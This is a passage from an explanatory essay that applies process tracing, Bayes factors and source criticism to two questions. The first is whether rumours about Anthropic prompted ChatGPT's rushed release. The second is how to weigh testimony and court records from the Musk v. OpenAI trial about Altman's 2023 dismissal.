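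BlenderBot is weak evidence that Anthropic in particular, rather than competitors in general, prompted OpenAI's rush. Meta released BlenderBot months before ChatGPT came out, yet OpenAI still shelved its own chatbot that autumn, according to Forbes. Evidently a competitor's chatbot was not enough by itself to cause a rush. However, BlenderBot flopped, and OpenAI would worry less about a flop from Meta than about a good product from its former colleagues.

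Altman's email about Stability shows that, six weeks before the order, he was already willing to release a model mainly so that a rival would not do it first. That makes it easier to believe that a rumour about Anthropic led him to act, but also that, without Anthropic, a rumour about another rival would have led him to act a little later. The other rival would then be like Billy's rock in the bottle example.

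The evidence is therefore stronger that rumours about Anthropic prompted the order than that the order would not have been given without them. A critic of Anthropic needs to show the second. Even that would cover only one way Anthropic's existence could have affected the date. Without Anthropic, Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left with him might have stayed at OpenAI. Inside Retail describes Amodei as one of the people responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT, so a chatbot could have come sooner if he had stayed. But he might instead have argued for holding it back, as Anthropic did with Claude. Evidence about rumours in November 2022 can't show which he would have done.

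### What document would settle it?

The best evidence would be a message from Altman or another leader, written in mid-November 2022, that explains the two-week deadline. If the writer gave Anthropic's chatbot as the reason, the message would be a smoking gun for the third step. Its date would matter as much as its wording, because if leaders had ordered a November release before they heard about Anthropic, the hypothesis would fail a hoop test and be rejected, even if people now remember events differently.

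To show that the order depended on Anthropic, an investigator would need another document, such as a release plan from early November in which OpenAI's leaders discussed Google, Meta and Stability and still scheduled the chatbots for 2023. Such a plan, followed by a change of date within days of the rumour, would be close to doubly decisive evidence of Anthropic's influence.

Mahoney's point about missing smoking guns helps in judging the lack of a published message naming Anthropic. That lack is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most companies' internal messages never become public and a lawsuit brings out only some of them. If every message between OpenAI's leaders from those two weeks became public and none mentioned Anthropic, that would be strong evidence against it.

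### Three common mistakes

Investigators often choose their tests after they have seen the evidence, and can then interpret the same fact either way. For example, ChatGPT's quiet launch could suggest that OpenAI was racing Anthropic and had no time for publicity, or that it wasn't racing, because a company trying to upstage a rival would have made more noise. Before using such evidence, the investigator should write down what the opposite finding would have meant. If a loud launch would also have supported the hypothesis, the quiet launch doesn't test it. Anyone who studies the case today has probably already read the Reuters story, so the fairest tests left are predictions about documents that nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

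Leaving rival hypotheses untested is another mistake. The first three rows of the evidence table make the Anthropic hypothesis look strong, but the hypothesis of a general fear of competitors would pass very similar hoop tests. The search for evidence can also favour one hypothesis. Reuters' story was about the feud between Altman and Amodei, so its reporters had good reason to ask about Anthropic and less reason to ask about Google.

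Investigators also mistake evidence that is consistent with a hypothesis for proof of it. Collier's example is Simpson, whose weapon was consistent with his guilt but did not demonstrate it. Likewise, the fear of "rival companies" in Roose's column is equally consistent with fear of Anthropic and fear of Google. People can make the same error when two events happen close together. Collier recalls another story in which Holmes insists that two events must be connected because the odds against a coincidence are enormous, but they turn out to be only tangentially related. A rumour and an order in the same fortnight are suggestive, but in mid-November OpenAI was also disappointed with its other tools, and Stable Diffusion was attracting attention.

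Several weak pieces of evidence can together support a hypothesis because, as Mahoney argues, a false hypothesis may pass one straw-in-the-wind test by luck but will seldom pass many. This holds only if the tests are independent. The two strongest rows for Anthropic, on what OpenAI's leaders heard and on why Altman acted, come from the same Reuters story, so they should count as little more than one.

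### From the route to the size

Even a complete set of documents would show only how the rumour led to the release, not how much earlier the release came as a result. If Altman had heard nothing about Anthropic, he might have given the same order two weeks later, or OpenAI might have kept to March 2023. The same four steps are consistent with either possibility. Anthropic hurried ChatGPT by about two weeks in the first case and about fifteen weeks in the second. Choosing between them requires a judgement about what other rivals would have done that winter. Estimating how many months sooner transformative AI would arrive as a result requires the further guesses that Karnofsky and the critic argued over.

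Tracing can still show which part of an estimate the evidence supports. The accounts of November 2022 support the critic's claim that Anthropic hurried the release of ChatGPT, but not the claim that it hurried GPT-4, on which most of the estimated three to five months depends. Officials had considered releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 before they heard the rumours about Anthropic, and it came out that month.

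## Putting numbers on the evidence

Classing one piece of evidence about ChatGPT as a hard hoop and another as a strong straw leaves open how much they prove together. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to combine them. It is simplest in terms of odds. A hypothesis with a probability of 40% has odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3, and the rule is

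posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The prior odds are the odds an investigator gives one hypothesis over its rival before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the rival. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a factor below 1 shifts them towards the rival.

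### The four tests as pairs of probabilities

Each process-tracing test uses two numbers, the chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true and the chance of finding it if the hypothesis is false. In *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014), the political scientist Andrew Bennett illustrated a smoking-gun test with chances of 20% and 5%, starting from a 40% probability that the hypothesis was true. If the evidence turns up, the Bayes factor is 0.20/0.05 = 4, the odds rise from 2/3 to 8/3, and the probability rises to 73%. If it does not, the Bayes factor is the ratio of the chances of not finding it, 0.80/0.95 = 0.84, and the probability falls to 36%.

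A hoop test is the reverse of a smoking gun test, because failing it changes the probability more than passing it does. Suppose the evidence has a 95% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Passing multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 and raises the probability from 40% to only 44%. Failing multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 and lowers the probability from 40% to 14%. The probabilities for all the tests except the smoking gun are invented.

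| Test | Chance of the evidence if true, if false | Bayes factor if found, if missing | Probability, from 40%, if found, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gun | 20%, 5% | 4, 0.84 | 73%, 36% |
| Hoop | 95%, 80% | 1.19, 0.25 | 44%, 14% |
| Straw in the wind | 60%, 40% | 1.5, 0.67 | 50%, 31% |
| Doubly decisive | 95%, 5% | 19, 0.05 | 93%, 3% |

No row reaches 0% or 100%, because a document may be wrong and the true explanation may not be among those considered. Bennett had earlier called passing a hoop test necessary for a hypothesis and passing a smoking-gun test sufficient, but he withdrew both words for this reason.

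Evidence that fits a hypothesis can still count against it. Roose's sources said that OpenAI's executives feared rival companies, which fits the claim that they feared Anthropic. But if a general fear of competitors would make such a remark more probable, the remark lowers the odds that they feared Anthropic in particular. The rule can also be used backwards to check one's own confidence. Anyone who moves from 40% to 95% after reading a news story has treated the story as about 28 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and should be able to defend that ratio.

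### Decibels

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think investigators can do without the four labels, because evidence differs only in degree. They measure the *weight of evidence* in decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor).

A factor of 1 has a weight of 0 decibels, a factor of 2 about 3, a factor of 10 has 10, and a factor of 1,000 has 30. Evidence for the rival has a negative weight. Multiplying factors is equivalent to adding their weights, so an investigator can keep a running total. Fairfield and Charman chose the scale because people perceive loudness roughly by ratios, and they hoped the comparison would make judgements more consistent. They suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence, the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. A factor of 4, as in Bennett's smoking gun, falls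 well short of that standard at 6 decibels.

Fairfield and Charman's worked case is a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield argued that the reform passed because the president publicly challenged the right-wing opposition to support it, during an election campaign in which the opposition's candidate was complaining about inequality. Government informants said the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman gave this 30 decibels against the theory that Chile's stable party system produced cooperation, since the party system had not changed in the meantime. They gave it only 3 decibels against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less at stake by 2005. Interviews with a finance ministry official and the former president added 10 decibels against each theory. The total is 40 decibels against the party-system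 theory, or odds of 10,000 to 1, and 13 against the other, or about 20 to 1. Investigators can therefore weigh a piece of evidence only against a named rival theory.

### Two analysts and twelve observations

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) uses the example of a researcher who asks why a democracy collapsed. One theory is that elites helped an authoritarian take power to keep the left out, and the rival theory is that weak institutions failed to stop him. Of the researcher's twelve observations, nine favour the elite theory, including a secret memo that sets out the plan, and three favour the rival.

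The researcher thinks each ordinary observation is 5 times as probable under the theory it favours, and the memo 50 times. The combined Bayes factor is

5⁸ × 50 × (1/5)³ = 156,250.

Starting from even odds, that leaves the rival a probability of about six in a million. A sceptical colleague accepts the same evidence but thinks an ordinary observation is only 1.5 times as probable, and the memo twice. The factor becomes

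1.5⁸ × 2 × (1/1.5)³ ≈ 15.2,

which leaves the rival about 6%. Nothing in either theory fixes the right numbers.

Sherry Zaks attacked this weakness. As López and colleagues summarise the objection, a researcher's own sense of how strong the evidence is can easily inflate the factor, and with it confidence in the favoured hypothesis. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) examined several promises made for the method, including that it guards against confirmation bias, and concluded that it currently "introduces more bias than it corrects for". Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that the critics had misunderstood the method, and took a much more favourable view of what it can do for qualitative research.

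Zaks is right about the headline number, and Fairfield and Charman had already conceded much of the point in 2017. They wrote that no clear procedure turns narrative evidence into exact probabilities, and that numbers can make vague judgements look more precise than they are. They had also found that a day or two of training was not enough, and that students' reasoning may get worse before it improves. Their better defence is that numbers show where analysts disagree. The two analysts of the collapsed democracy differ by a factor of about 10,000, or 40 decibels. Only 14 of those decibels come from the memo and the other 26 come from the ordinary observations, so the analysts would waste their time arguing mainly about the memo.

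### Counting instead of weighing

Both analysts agree that nine observations favour one theory and three favour the other. López and colleagues calculate a Bayes factor from those counts alone. Two of them had already tried a counting method in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing* (2025), but it measured only how badly the evidence fitted the rival theory. The newer method compares the evidence for both theories.

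Let θ be the share of all the evidence the researcher could have found that favours the hypothesis. The method assumes that θ is above one half if the hypothesis is right, and at or below one half if the rival is right. If the observations are independent, the probability of nine favourable observations in twelve for a given θ is 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³. This is about 0.24 if θ is 0.7, and 0.001 if θ is 0.3. Neither the hypothesis nor the rival gives an exact value for θ, so the *uniform-weights factor* averages the probability with equal weight over all values from one half to 1 for the hypothesis, and from 0 to one half for the rival.

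The ratio of those averages needs no calculus:

1. Drop 13 balls at random on a line from 0 to 1 and paint one of them. Its position is θ.
2. Let the other 12 balls be the observations. Each favours the hypothesis if it lands to the left of the painted ball, which has probability θ.
3. If nine land to the left, the painted ball is the tenth from the left. It therefore lies in the left half of the line only if at least ten of the 13 balls do.
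4. Each ball is equally likely to land in either half, so this is the chance of at least ten heads in 13 tosses of a coin, 378/8,192. The chance that θ is above one half is the remaining 7,814/8,192.

The painted ball was equally likely to land in either half, so the prior odds were 1 and the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor, 7,814/378 ≈ 20.67.

The *worst-case factor* uses the value of θ that most helps the rival. With nine of twelve observations against the rival, that value is one half, and the probability of these counts is 220/4,096 = 0.0537. Under the hypothesis, the average probability of the same counts over values of θ above one half is 0.147. The factor is therefore 0.147/0.0537 ≈ 2.73.

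López and colleagues set the rival aside only if the uniform-weights factor is at least 20 and the worst-case factor is above 1. If the prior odds are even, a factor of 20 leaves the rival with a probability below 5%. A worst-case factor above 1 means that the counts are less probable under the rival, however its values of θ are weighted. Nine favourable observations out of twelve pass both tests, but only just. If one of the nine were recoded as unfavourable, the factors would fall to about 6.5 and 1.1.

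Counting all values of θ equally is also a choice. A researcher who expects plenty of evidence for both theories, whichever is true, gets 7.35 instead of 20.67. One who expects almost no evidence for the false theory gets 28.08.

The method also tests only whether most of the discoverable evidence favours a hypothesis, while most investigators want to know whether the hypothesis is true, and a true hypothesis may have most of the evidence against it. Suppose a rumour about Anthropic did cause the ChatGPT order. OpenAI's public statements about wanting feedback could still outnumber the documents that mention Anthropic, and one private message from Altman could outweigh all those statements. López and colleagues allow for this by letting a researcher count a strong item several times. If the memo counts as ten ordinary observations, the factors become 2,337 and 143. But choosing ten requires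 a judgement about strength, which counting was supposed to avoid.

López and colleagues also tried the method on six published studies. Two AI agents, one sympathetic to each study's thesis and one sceptical, coded the observations, and only those they agreed on counted. In a study of Catholic politics in nineteenth-century Prussia, they agreed on 10 of 24 observations. Five studies passed on unweighted counts. The sixth, on a Norwegian benefits reform, had seven observations for its thesis and four against, and passed only when a letter giving the policymakers' reason got extra weight.

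### How lopsided could the search have been?

Investigators find what they look for. López and colleagues describe this with a *bias factor* ω: a search with ω = 2 is twice as likely to turn up any given item that favours the hypothesis as any given item that favours the rival. The chance that a found item is favourable then rises from θ to

ωθ / (ωθ + 1 − θ).

If the evidence is evenly split but a search is twice as likely to find a favourable observation as an unfavourable one, two thirds of what it finds will, on average, favour the hypothesis. Among twelve observations, it would find nine or more favourable ones about 39% of the time, compared with 7% for an unbiased search.

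The researcher raises ω from 1 until either Bayes factor falls to its threshold. When nine of twelve observations are favourable, that happens at 1.01, so a search only 1% more likely to find favourable evidence would undo the conclusion. If the memo counts as ten observations, the conclusion holds up to 2.33. In a real study of how Wikipedia became reliable, all twelve agreed observations favoured the author's thesis, and ω would have had to reach 5.49 to undo the conclusion. People who know the archives or the informants can then debate whether the search was that biased, which the calculation does not measure.

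### The ChatGPT evidence in numbers

Applying either method to the evidence on ChatGPT requires two hypotheses that cannot both be true. Fairfield and Charman handle overlapping explanations by restating them as exclusive ones, such as "mostly this" and "mostly that". Here the hypothesis is that rumours about Anthropic prompted Altman's two-week deadline. The rival hypothesis is that a general fear of competitors prompted it and the rumours made no difference.

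Seven of the twelve items in the earlier evidence table barely help distinguish between the two hypotheses. For example, both imply that OpenAI had planned a later launch. The other five items appear below, with illustrative Bayes factors from two imaginary analysts, one who finds the case for Anthropic fairly good and one who is sceptical.

| Evidence | Analyst's factor | Sceptic's factor | Side it counts for |
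|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders heard of Anthropic's chatbot just before the order | 5 | 2 | Anthropic |
| Four people recalled that the news prompted the order | 4 | 2 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI had not hurried after Meta released BlenderBot | 2 | 1.25 | Anthropic |
| Roose's sources mentioned rival companies in general | 0.5 | 0.5 | General fear |
| Altman had wanted to release a model before Stability AI did | 0.5 | 0.5 | General fear |
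| All five, if independent | 10 | 1.25 | 3 of 5 for Anthropic |

Starting from even odds, the analyst reaches 91% and the sceptic 56%. Most of the gap comes from the two items in the Reuters story, so further evidence on those would help most. The counts support the Anthropic hypothesis much less strongly. Three of the five observations favour it, which gives a uniform-weights factor of 1.9 and a worst-case factor of 0.7, so it fails both thresholds. This is partly because so little evidence is public, since five observations cannot produce a factor of 20 unless they all agree.

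### Four sources or one?

Multiplying Bayes factors is valid only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Otherwise, the investigator has to ask how probable each new observation is given those already counted. Fairfield and Charman did this informally in the Chilean case, treating the official's interview and the president's as one piece of evidence because the two had surely discussed the reform.

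The strength of the evidence from Reuters' four sources depends heavily on whether they formed their views separately. Suppose each source would name Anthropic as the reason with a probability of 60% if it was the reason and 20% if it was not, so that one account multiplies the odds by 3. If the four formed their views separately, their accounts together multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, which turns even odds into a probability of almost 99%. If three of them were repeating what the fourth had told them, they would have agreed with the fourth whether or not Anthropic was the reason, so their accounts add no evidence. The four accounts together then multiply the odds by only 3, and the probability is 75%.

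Partial dependence gives a total between the two figures, closer to the lower one than one might guess. Suppose each of the three had an even chance of repeating the fourth. Each would then name Anthropic with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8 if Anthropic was the reason, and 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6 if it was not. Each further account has a factor of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and the total is 3 × 1.33³, or about 7.

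Counting observations has the same problem. Four accounts entered as four observations, with none opposing, give factors of 31 and 6.2, which pass both thresholds, but the same accounts entered as one observation give factors of 3 and 1.5.

The analyst's factor of 4 for the four recollections already treats them as little better than one. But those recollections may also depend on the item above them in the table. People who remember that the rumour arrived just before the order would suppose that it caused the order, whether or not it did. If so, the recollections add nothing, and the analyst's total drops from 10 to 2.5, which gives a probability of 71% from even prior odds. The count becomes two of four, which gives a uniform-weights factor of 1.

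López and colleagues show that even slight dependence between observations matters. They gave every pair of the twelve observations the same correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly the two tend to agree. The uniform-weights factor falls from 20.67 to 13.78 at a correlation of 0.02, and to 2.21 at 0.30. Dependence also makes lopsided counts more common by chance. If each observation is equally likely to favor either side, nine or more of the twelve favor a given side 7% of the time when the observations are independent and 29% of the time at a correlation of 0.30.

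### Causal models

The main alternative comes from Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, who apply Bayes' rule to an explicit causal model. Fairfield and Charman describe a version in which each case belongs to one of four types. The action prevents the outcome in an *adverse* case and produces it in a *beneficial* case. In a *chronic* case the outcome never happens, and in a *destined* case it always does, with or without the action. "Beneficial" is a medical term here and does not mean that the outcome is good.

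Updating means discarding the possibilities that the facts rule out. Humphreys and Jacobs's chapter *Bayesian Answers* illustrates this with a family with two children. Learning that they are not both girls leaves three equally likely combinations, so the chance that both are boys is one in three. The earlier example of 100 histories, where an action made an AI race more likely, has 60 destined, 20 beneficial and 20 chronic. Once the action and the race have both happened, the chronic ones drop out, and 20 of the remaining 80 are beneficial, which gives the 25% probability of necessity. The investigator can then update that figure with evidence about the particular case. A memo 4 times as probable in a beneficial history as in a destined one would raise it to 57%, and one 30 times as probable would raise it to 91%.

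Fairfield and Charman find the types cumbersome for explaining a single case, because nobody can observe them and they don't describe how the cause worked. But the distinction between beneficial and destined cases matters for judging backfire, because the action made a difference only in the beneficial ones.

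## How far to trust memoirs, testimony and court records about AI labs

The Bayes factors for the ChatGPT evidence depended on guesses about people, such as whether Reuters' four anonymous sources knew what had motivated Altman or had only heard it from one another. Historians approach such questions with *source criticism*, which means assessing who produced a document, when, why and what they knew. The largest public record about any AI lab comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026, and much of it concerns the board's firing of Altman in November 2023.

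### Six questions about a source

1. Who produced it?
2. When, and how long after the events?
3. For whom?
4. Did the author witness the events or hear about them from somebody else?
5. What did the author stand to gain or lose?
6. Does it repeat another source?

A document can be better evidence for one claim than for another. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of the laboratory. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk who carried messages between him and the others, emailed him that Altman was "great with keeping the non-profit". Her email, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), is first-hand evidence of what she told Musk but second-hand evidence of what Altman thought. Altman's own email to the founders that month, in which he said he remained "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit structure,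 is better evidence of his position. But he knew that Musk, whose money OpenAI needed, would read it, and he could expect Zilis to pass on whatever he told her, so neither email shows what he would have said in private.

A document written at the time, such as the founders' early emails, is usually better evidence than a memory. On 1 October 2025, less than two years after he helped to dismiss Altman, Sutskever gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he cannot say for certain which director asked him to write his memo against Altman, when they asked, or in what words. The memo survives, and he wrote it before anyone knew that Altman would be back within days of his dismissal.

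A statement against the speaker's own interest also deserves extra weight, since people seldom invent things that damage them, but it must have been against their interest when they made it. In December 2016 Musk emailed colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because its staff felt less urgency. That was awkward for him in 2026, when he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, but it did not hurt him in 2016. The email is still valuable because he could not have written it to influence a lawsuit he filed more than seven years later.

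### How a trial shapes its record

Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission and enriched themselves with the help of his $38 million in donations, and that Microsoft had aided them. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor. Jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses and had hundreds of exhibits to consider, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had the lawyers publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m., so outsiders can read much of the evidence.

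Each side in the trial between Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft presented evidence that helped its own case, so the record differs from what a historian would have collected. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their case and gave Microsoft eight. They could call only the witnesses and use only the exhibits on lists they had filed in advance, unless the judge agreed to an addition. Google was not a party, so nobody had much reason to produce evidence on whether OpenAI's founding made Google hurry, although the claim that the founding backfired depends on that link.

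Some documents are missing from court records because nobody asked for them. Sutskever wrote a second memo, about Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer complained that they had not produced it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had never requested it.

The judge also keeps evidence out. Her rulings in the same court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) covered several items that bear directly on OpenAI's history:

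| Material | What the judge allowed | Her main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An inquiry into Altman's dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI had hired | Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers | Testing the inquiry would take a trial of its own |
| Decisions by the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring | Witnesses could mention the negotiations but not the result | Nobody from either office would be there to answer questions |
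| A Wall Street Journal article of March 2025 about the dismissal | Nothing, even where a director's deposition quoted it | Hearsay: no witness had written it |
| An Economist article by the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Lawyers could ask Toner about it | She had written it |
| A former executive's posts about why he left OpenAI | Nothing | Hearsay, and irrelevant to the purpose Musk gave |
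| Four opinions from the AI researcher Stuart Russell | Three, but not that AI's risks could become catastrophic | The fourth leaned on other people's probabilities and could prejudice the jury |

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts distrust it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. Excluding a statement as hearsay does not mean that it is false. A historian can still use it, but should give less weight to statements that nobody has had a chance to challenge.

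Chance and court rules both affected what jurors saw. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reported that Musk's lawyers failed to object to one document during his cross-examination, which allowed in evidence about his $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* recounts that Musk texted Brockman about settling and, when Brockman suggested that he drop his claims against individuals, threatened to make Brockman and Altman "the most hated men in America". Historians can consider the threat as evidence of Musk's motives, but jurors could not because the judge had barred any mention of settlement talks.

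Witnesses had to stay out of the courtroom until they had testified, which makes it harder for one to echo another. This helped less than it might have because the court had already released parts of most of the main witnesses' depositions. Readers of those depositions also have to separate the questions from the answers. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's link to that funder, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Together, the questions could suggest that people with ties to Anthropic were behind Altman's dismissal. Sutskever's answers established some of the relationships, one of them only vaguely, but they did not establish anything about a plot.

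### What the verdict settled

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it as the court's own and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) explains that the jurors had to decide about the time limit first, so they never weighed whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him. The trial had covered only three of his dozens of claims.

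OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters outside the courthouse that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", but the jury made no such finding. Local News Matters reports that Savitt conceded the decision did not resolve whether his clients had stayed true to their mission. This concession was correct and went against his clients' interest.

Critics of OpenAI can make the opposite mistake and treat the testimony about Altman's dishonesty as proved because he won on a technicality. The jurors never had to say whom they believed, so the verdict doesn't confirm that testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported after the first two weeks that no conclusive document had appeared, and quoted the judge as saying that the case came down to whom the jurors believed.

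Because the case was about a charity's money, the judge had made clear that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) noted. The trial's near-silence about catastrophe therefore doesn't mean that the evidence for catastrophic risk was weak.

The record is much better at establishing what particular people wrote and when. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, warned Musk in an email that a laboratory unable to compete with Google but still publishing its research "might in fact be making things worse". Google could copy any advance and use it at scale, so OpenAI would be helping it "for free". Somebody who knew OpenAI well had described one way it could backfire only two years after it opened, which matters for judging whether its later decisions were wise. But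 Karpathy was agreeing with his employer, who had just proposed a major expansion of Tesla's own AI work, and his email is not evidence that Google copied anything important.

Brockman's private journal does well on most of the six questions because he wrote it at the time, for himself, about his own thoughts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes an entry from 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is strong evidence that he thought about becoming very rich while OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but weaker evidence that money drove his decisions, since people write down wishes they don't act on. He testified that the mission had been his first priority, but by then he had a stake worth almost $30 billion, which gave him a strong reason to say so. The Next Web also reports that he called the nonprofit mission "a lie"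 in the journal. Those two words can't show whether he thought the mission was already false or feared that a change of plan would make it so, so anyone relying on them should read the whole entry.

Trial documents can also help with questions that neither side was asking. On 30 September 2022 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management, which she apparently gave to him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her as writing that "we constantly get pressure to change priorities". About six weeks later OpenAI's leaders dropped their plans and gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot. If such reversals were common under Altman, this one needs less of a special explanation, which slightly weakens the case that a rumour about Anthropic prompted it. Musk's lawyers wanted the list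 as evidence of Altman's character, and Murati wrote it to improve her working conditions, so neither had any reason to slant it on the origins of ChatGPT.

### Who knew what about Altman's dismissal

On 16 November 2023 four directors, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, signed the document that removed Altman. OpenAI announced the dismissal the next day. Sutskever had sent the other three a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman, on the first page, of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a disappearing format because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

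Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that most or all of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about other claims in the memo, including one that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap or anyone else. He also relied on Murati for the claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and for his account of what Altman had said about a safety review of a new model. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

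That admission makes Sutskever look careless, which is a reason to believe it. But he still owned shares in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers, and OpenAI gained from the admission. His answers about the screenshots are convincing mainly because they are specific and Murati could have contradicted them.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner when they attacked Altman's credibility. On many points the three witnesses amount to one source, so their testimony on those points should enter a Bayes factor as a single piece of evidence.

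| Witness | Knew at first hand | Learned from others | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Her own dealings with Altman | The Y Combinator story | Supplied evidence against Altman, then supported his return |
| Sutskever | His own dealings with Altman, the board's discussions | Most of the episodes in his memo | Owns OpenAI shares and runs another AI company |
| Toner and McCauley | What Altman told the board, and why they voted as they did | Altman's treatment of his executives | Lost their seats when he returned |
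| Altman | What he said and meant | The board's private reasons | His job and reputation were at stake |

The three accounts don't overlap completely. Sutskever said, from direct knowledge, that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors knew for themselves whether Altman had told them about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund or the release of ChatGPT, both of which Field lists among the alleged reasons for the dismissal. Fortune (2026) reports Toner's testimony that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision, and Field adds that she said his and Murati's concerns had advanced the board's own. So several people's separate dealings with Altman support the claim that he misled people, although many of the particular stories come through Murati and the Y Combinator story has hardly any support.

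Murati's own documents are hard to reconcile. In her deposition, she stood by her criticisms of Altman. Yet during the weekend after his dismissal she exchanged 78 texts with him in 14 hours, hoped that Microsoft's chief executive could help "undo this", and was the first to sign a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". This is shrewd, but it is a guess about motive from somebody Murati had let down. The texts are good evidence of what Murati wanted Altman to believe, but weaker evidence of what she thought, because she might soon be working for him again.

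To judge whether the dismissal backfired, we need to know what the directors were trying to prevent. Murati texted Altman that they did not want his "hand on agi". She was well placed to know because she was in touch with the directors that night, but she was reporting their views to the man they had just removed. Toner's later testimony stressed deceit and resistance to the board's oversight. The two accounts are consistent, because directors who couldn't rely on what Altman told them would hardly want him in charge of AGI. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. This suggests that the directors meant to reduce a danger, not just to settle a quarrel among managers, though Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

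The record contains much less evidence about why the directors failed. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The published transcript breaks off just after Musk's lawyer asks him why the directors gave in, and resumes 131 pages later.

### Books, company statements, leaks and former staff

The main books on these events, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Hagey's *The Optimist*, both from 2025, rely on large numbers of interviews. Hao and Hagey could question people no lawyer had called to testify, and could ask about anything, but readers often can't tell who told them what. Sutskever's deposition gives a rare chance to check. Lawyers showed him a Wall Street Journal article, later excluded by the judge, that Hagey had written shortly before her book came out. He had not spoken to her for it. He confirmed a sentence saying he had been waiting until the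 make-up of the board would allow Altman's removal. He corrected another, which said he was astounded because he had expected employees to cheer. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Two sentences are too few to give an error rate, but they suggest that a writer relying on other people's accounts may describe a person's plans more accurately than his feelings.

Transformer's reviewer thought that two books had settled why the board acted, but agreement between books is weaker evidence if their authors interviewed the same people, and anonymity makes this hard to find out. Authors can at least correct their books, as Hao did with a figure for the water use of a planned data centre in Chile, which a confusion of units had greatly inflated. Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could fill part of the gap left by Google's absence from the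 trial, because Mallaby had long access to Hassabis. But it gives Hassabis's view of who started the race, and Hassabis has an interest in the answer.

Company statements are reliable evidence of what a company wanted the public to think at the time. OpenAI's 2024 post about its dispute with Musk quoted genuine emails, but OpenAI chose them. Its press release on the WilmerHale inquiry is also selective, and readers can't test the inquiry's reasoning from a summary. Leaked files are less polished and may reveal what a company would never release. But leakers also choose what to include, and unlike parties to a lawsuit, they face no opponent entitled to demand the documents they left out.

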